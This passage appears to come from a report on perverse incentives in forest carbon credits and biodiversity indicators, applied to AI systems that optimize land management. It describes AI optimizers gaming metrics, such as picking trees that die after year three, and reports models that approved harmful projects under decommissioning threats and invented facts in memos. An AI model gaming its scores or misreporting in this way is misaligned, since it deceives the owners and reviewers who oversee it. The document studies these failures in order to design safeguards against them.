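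Three of the researchers help run Canopy PACT. The test covered only moist tropical forest and one start year. Pauly and colleagues from the REDD+ industry (2024) accept that looking back can show whether a baseline was reasonable, although nobody can prove that a counterfactual is accurate.

Ex post crediting need not delay payment, because under current methods developers already receive credits only after measuring forest loss inside the project. But developers would not know in advance how many credits they could sell, which would make it harder to raise money. The UK's Woodland Carbon Code lets landowners choose between credits based on forecasts and more valuable ones issued after verification. Verra's VM0047 method already uses ex post comparisons for tree planting. Washington State Department of Ecology's *Adopted revisions to Ecology's US Forest Offset protocol* (2026) instead changes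 the baseline and leakage calculations for managed private forests.

Placebo tests would also suit AI systems. Before trusting a score, an owner could apply the scoring method to land that the system never touched. If the score shows a benefit there, the method is biased. Rau and colleagues propose a public set of placebo sites, split into training and test sets, as in machine learning. Real outcomes would arrive too late for most training, but an owner could use them to decide whether the system should manage more land.

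### Discounting uncertain claims

A scheme can also issue fewer credits when an estimate is uncertain. Suppose a country seems to have saved 1,000 hectares of forest, with a standard error of 400 hectares. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lower 95% limit is:

1,000 − 1.645 × 400 = 342 hectares

A cautious scheme would credit only those 342 hectares. Schneider and colleagues report that the draft TREES formula shrinks this kind of deduction by more than two thirds, so the country would receive credit for more than 780 hectares. The formula also covers only measurement errors and leaves out the biggest uncertainty, which is whether past deforestation would have continued.

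If that uncertainty were included, a country that really cut deforestation by 20% might earn nothing, because deforestation varies so much. Swinfield and colleagues suggest that buyers could reduce their risk by spreading purchases over several projects, but this would not remove an error that all the projects share.

An AI optimizer could rank its plans by a cautious estimate in the same way. Suppose plan A should store 100 tonnes per hectare, with a standard error of 10, and plan B should store 130, with a standard error of 50. The lower limits are about 84 and 48, so the system would choose A. This makes it less likely to pick a plan whose storage was overestimated by chance, but only if its standard errors are accurate. For a planting density that nobody has tried, a model's estimate can be wrong even when its standard error is small, so designers should also keep plans close to conditions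 that the data cover.

### Paying for survival and letting forests return

The Philippine programme already paid for survival, but certified sites later declined sharply, so it mostly rewarded groups for keeping trees alive until the third year. Payments over ten years or more, based on independent counts at randomly chosen plots, would give groups a reason to keep weeding. The Philippine groups that expected income from timber did keep tending their trees, which is indirect evidence that longer-term payments would help.

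Carbon schemes have the same problem on a larger scale. Schneider and colleagues report that slash-and-burn farming reversed all the emission reductions from a World Bank-supported programme in Zambézia, Mozambique. Under the draft TREES rules, a jurisdiction could leave at any time, and ART would then cancel only that jurisdiction's buffer credits. Costa Rica, Ghana and Guyana had each proposed putting just 5% of their credits in the buffer.

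An AI system rewarded for tree survival at year three might likewise choose trees that live three years and then die. To prevent this, its owner would have to keep checking old sites and count later deaths against the system.

Letting forest grow back naturally avoids many of these problems because there are no seedlings to buy or replace. It works best where seeds can still arrive and the soil has not deteriorated too far. On badly degraded land, planting may be the only way to restore trees within a few decades.

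An optimizer can recommend natural regrowth only if doing nothing is one of its options. It also needs a score that compares planted land with similar unplanted land. Otherwise, the score would count trees that would have grown anyway as gains from planting.

### Would better measurement help?

More accurate monitoring inside REDD+ projects would have prevented very little over-crediting, since Swinfield and colleagues traced only about 2% of the excess credits to measurements made there.

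Better data would help more with choosing the comparison land. Rau and colleagues matched plots by travel time, but they used a static map that did not reflect new roads or settlements. Yearly maps of human activity could improve the matches. Better estimates of carbon per hectare would help too, since a 10% overestimate inflates the claimed emission reductions by 10%.

AI already does some of this work. In 2023, Nico Lang and colleagues used deep learning to map the height of the world's trees at 10-metre resolution, combining satellite images with laser measurements from space. According to Swinfield and colleagues, one of the six REDD+ evaluations used random forests, a machine-learning method, to help find comparison plots. People use these systems to measure and compare forests, not to choose how to manage them.

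The accuracy of forest maps also varies between places. Gamarra and colleagues cite an overall accuracy of 91% for the European Union's map of tropical moist forests, but note that small-scale farming in the Congo Basin is harder to detect than large clearings in South America. An optimizer that used this map could favour projects in the Congo Basin because the map missed more of the clearing there. Field checks should therefore include extra visits to the sites that score best.

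### Do richer indicators escape the problem?

The Convention on Biological Diversity called for protecting 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020. It also called for these areas to be well managed, connected and representative of different ecosystems. Barnes, Glew and colleagues argue in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* that governments concentrated on the percentages, which they could raise most easily by choosing large areas where protection cost little, often because nobody wanted to use the land. The representation of different ecosystems improved no more than it would have if governments had chosen places at random.

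Barnes and colleagues prefer measures of outcomes, such as the Red List Index, which tracks species' risk of extinction. Each species scores from 0 for "least concern" to 5 for "extinct", and the index is:

index = 1 − (sum of the scores) ÷ (5 × number of species)

Adrian Newton warned in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (2011) that this kind of indicator could also become less reliable once it is a target. Under the index's formula, for example, moving two species from "near threatened" to "least concern" raises the index twice as much as moving one from "critically endangered" to "endangered". If the costs were the same, an optimizer would choose the two near-threatened species, even if the critically endangered one died out a few years later. The index also does not register declines too small to change a species' category.

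Counting species is worse. Fletcher, Green and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* that one new individual can add a species to the count, whereas every individual of a species must disappear to remove it. Woodland birds became more numerous and varied as trees returned to an abandoned farm in northeast England over 33 years, but the total number of bird species fell because farmland birds left, so a successful restoration would look like a failure by that measure.

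In southwestern Ghana, low-yield farms had more bird species than high-yield ones, so judging by species count would favour spreading low-yield farming across the landscape. But Fletcher and colleagues report that producing the region's food this way would reduce almost half of the species to less than half the population they would have without farming. High-yield farming on less land would reduce no species that far. They recommend tracking the populations of individual species, especially those that conservation is meant to help. This is a much better indicator, though an optimizer could still neglect species that nobody counted.

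In *The mismeasure of conservation* (2021), Pressey, Visconti and colleagues propose targets for impact, meaning the loss avoided and recovery achieved compared with no protection. An impact target would give little credit for protecting remote land that nobody was going to clear. But measuring impact requires an estimate of what would have happened without protection, and whoever makes that estimate could exaggerate the expected loss, as REDD+ developers did. Richer indicators close some loopholes, but they work best when an independent party also makes this estimate.

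### Safeguards for an AI optimizer

Designers can also limit what an optimizer may do and how much land it may affect. Several of these safeguards have had some kind of ecological test, but none of the tests shows that a capable system could safely manage a real forest.

| Safeguard | Closest ecological test |
|---|---|
| Hard limits on harm | Marxan, the reserve-planning program, must meet a minimum for each species |
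| Several objectives | Simulated boreal forests and text-based tasks |
| Audits on unseen measures | None for an optimizer; researchers tested a similar check on medical advice |
| Small trials with control sites | Rangers tested PAWS, which predicts poaching, in the field |
| Training on ecological knowledge | Written decisions and investment memos |
| Human approval | Routine with planning software, but with little evidence on how often reviewers catch bad plans |

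**Hard limits.** In the earlier 100-hectare example, a carbon-only system replaced all the mixed forest with plantation. A rule reserving 25 hectares for mixed forest would have produced the owner's best plan if that forest took up 7 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year. At 9 tonnes, the best plan was to keep all 100 hectares as mixed forest, so the same rule would protect far too little. Optimizers often go right up to a limit, so designers should leave a margin for error. Someone also has to enforce the limit, which Chile failed to do when landowners replaced native forest.

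Giving an AI system several objectives does not always prevent harm. Adding a permafrost reward did not help one BoreaRL agent, which barely learned from it, and a weighted sum lets extra carbon make up for other losses. Hard limits are therefore better for irreversible damage, while weights suit ordinary trade-offs, such as between timber and grazing.

**Audits on unseen measures.** An owner could train a system on carbon and audit it on streamflow, bird numbers and villagers' access to firewood. A carbon score that rose while the other measures fell would be a clear warning. Auditors should keep some measures secret and change them from time to time so that the audit doesn't become another target.

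**Small trials.** The owner could randomly divide similar sites into those the system manages and those it leaves alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

number of sites = 16 × (normal variation between sites ÷ expected difference)²

If carbon typically varies by 30 tonnes per hectare between sites and the system adds 10, each group needs about 144 sites. With 20 sites per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 27 tonnes or more. Small trials can therefore reveal severe harm but are poor at confirming a modest benefit. Trials also need to start with actions that people can reverse, such as changing a patrol route, which rangers can do the next day, rather than clearing old forest, which nobody can replace quickly.

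### Training models on how people and nature depend on each other

Developers can also try to change how a system makes decisions instead of limiting its actions. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, trained language models on 934 documents rewritten from scientific papers, mixed with more general text. The documents were meant to teach that people and nature depend on each other, that an AI system's abilities depend on both, and that irreversible damage removes future options. The training used no scores or examples of preferred answers.

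In one test, a model under increasing pressure split a production quota between a harmful source and a harmless one. Another was a multiple-choice test from an earlier study by the same researchers, in which a lower score means fewer harmful choices.

| Model | Harmful quota decisions, before → after | Multiple-choice score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 of 300 → 0 of 300 | 0.545 → 0.236 |
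| Qwen3.6-27B | 105 of 300 → 3 of 300 | 0.555 → 0.059 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11 of 300 → 0 of 297 | 0.209 → 0.045 |
| Phi-4 | 52 of 300 → 6 of 300 | 0.418 → 0.373 |
| Qwen3-30B | 109 of 300 → 85 of 300 | 0.250 → 0.004 |

All five models improved on both tests, but not consistently. Llama made no harmful quota decisions after training, yet it still chose the harmful answer on 14 of 22 multiple-choice questions under maximum pressure. Qwen3-30B showed the opposite pattern. A developer who used only one of these tests could badly misjudge either model.

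To check whether the ecological content mattered, Northen and Wang trained a smaller model on similar documents without it. That model found the option that was good for everyone in 17 of 40 scenarios, compared with 22 before training and 33 after the ecological training. This is evidence that the content helped, although it comes from a single run. The control documents left out all three lessons, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The lesson about AI's own abilities is the most questionable, because a model that protects nature for its own benefit might stop if it found a substitute.

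In the most realistic test, Qwen3.6-27B had to decide whether to finance development projects. The proposals described the site without naming the ecological harm, so the model had to recognize, for example, that "bushes" caught in a fishing net were coral. The table shows how often it declined the 27 bad proposals.

| Instructions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 99% | 74% |
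| Approve as much as possible or face decommissioning | 16% | 72% |
| Maximum pressure | 35% | 70% |
| Decommissioning threat, plus an instruction to sound green but follow the numbers | 4% | 53% |

The trained model resisted pressure much better than the original. Without pressure, however, it declined fewer bad proposals, and it usually approved the rest with conditions. There was also no control model of this size, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra training itself.

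Northen and Wang also checked whether the models would put nature above people. In one quota scenario, children would go hungry unless the model got food in a way that harmed the ecosystem. The four models with reported results fed the children every time, before and after training. A strict ban on ecological harm would have left the children hungry, which is a good argument for letting people authorize exceptions.

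Like the earlier study, these tests did not include a green-sounding target such as stored carbon, so they don't show whether the training would help an AI system that optimizes ecosystem indicators.

### Human approval of irreversible steps

Requiring a person to approve felling, draining or planting on natural grassland would prevent a system from doing permanent damage on its own, but that person still needs accurate information. Judges flagged invented facts, such as species names and consultations that never happened, in about a quarter of the responses they checked from the trained model and one in six from the original model. A reviewer who read only the system's memo could reject a good project or approve a bad one because of an invented fact.

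Reviewers should see the underlying maps and field records, and a second person should check the facts before an irreversible decision. Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to say no. In the Philippines, field officers said headquarters had ignored their warnings about planting quotas, so an approval step there might have changed very little.

The people who use the land should also have a say. Rainforest Foundation US's *TREES 3.0 Standard Review Outcomes Analysis for Indigenous Peoples and Local Communities* describes concerns that jurisdictions had not meaningfully consulted communities or respected their right to give or refuse consent. An official in the capital can approve every step of an AI system's plan without knowing that a village depends on the land for grazing.
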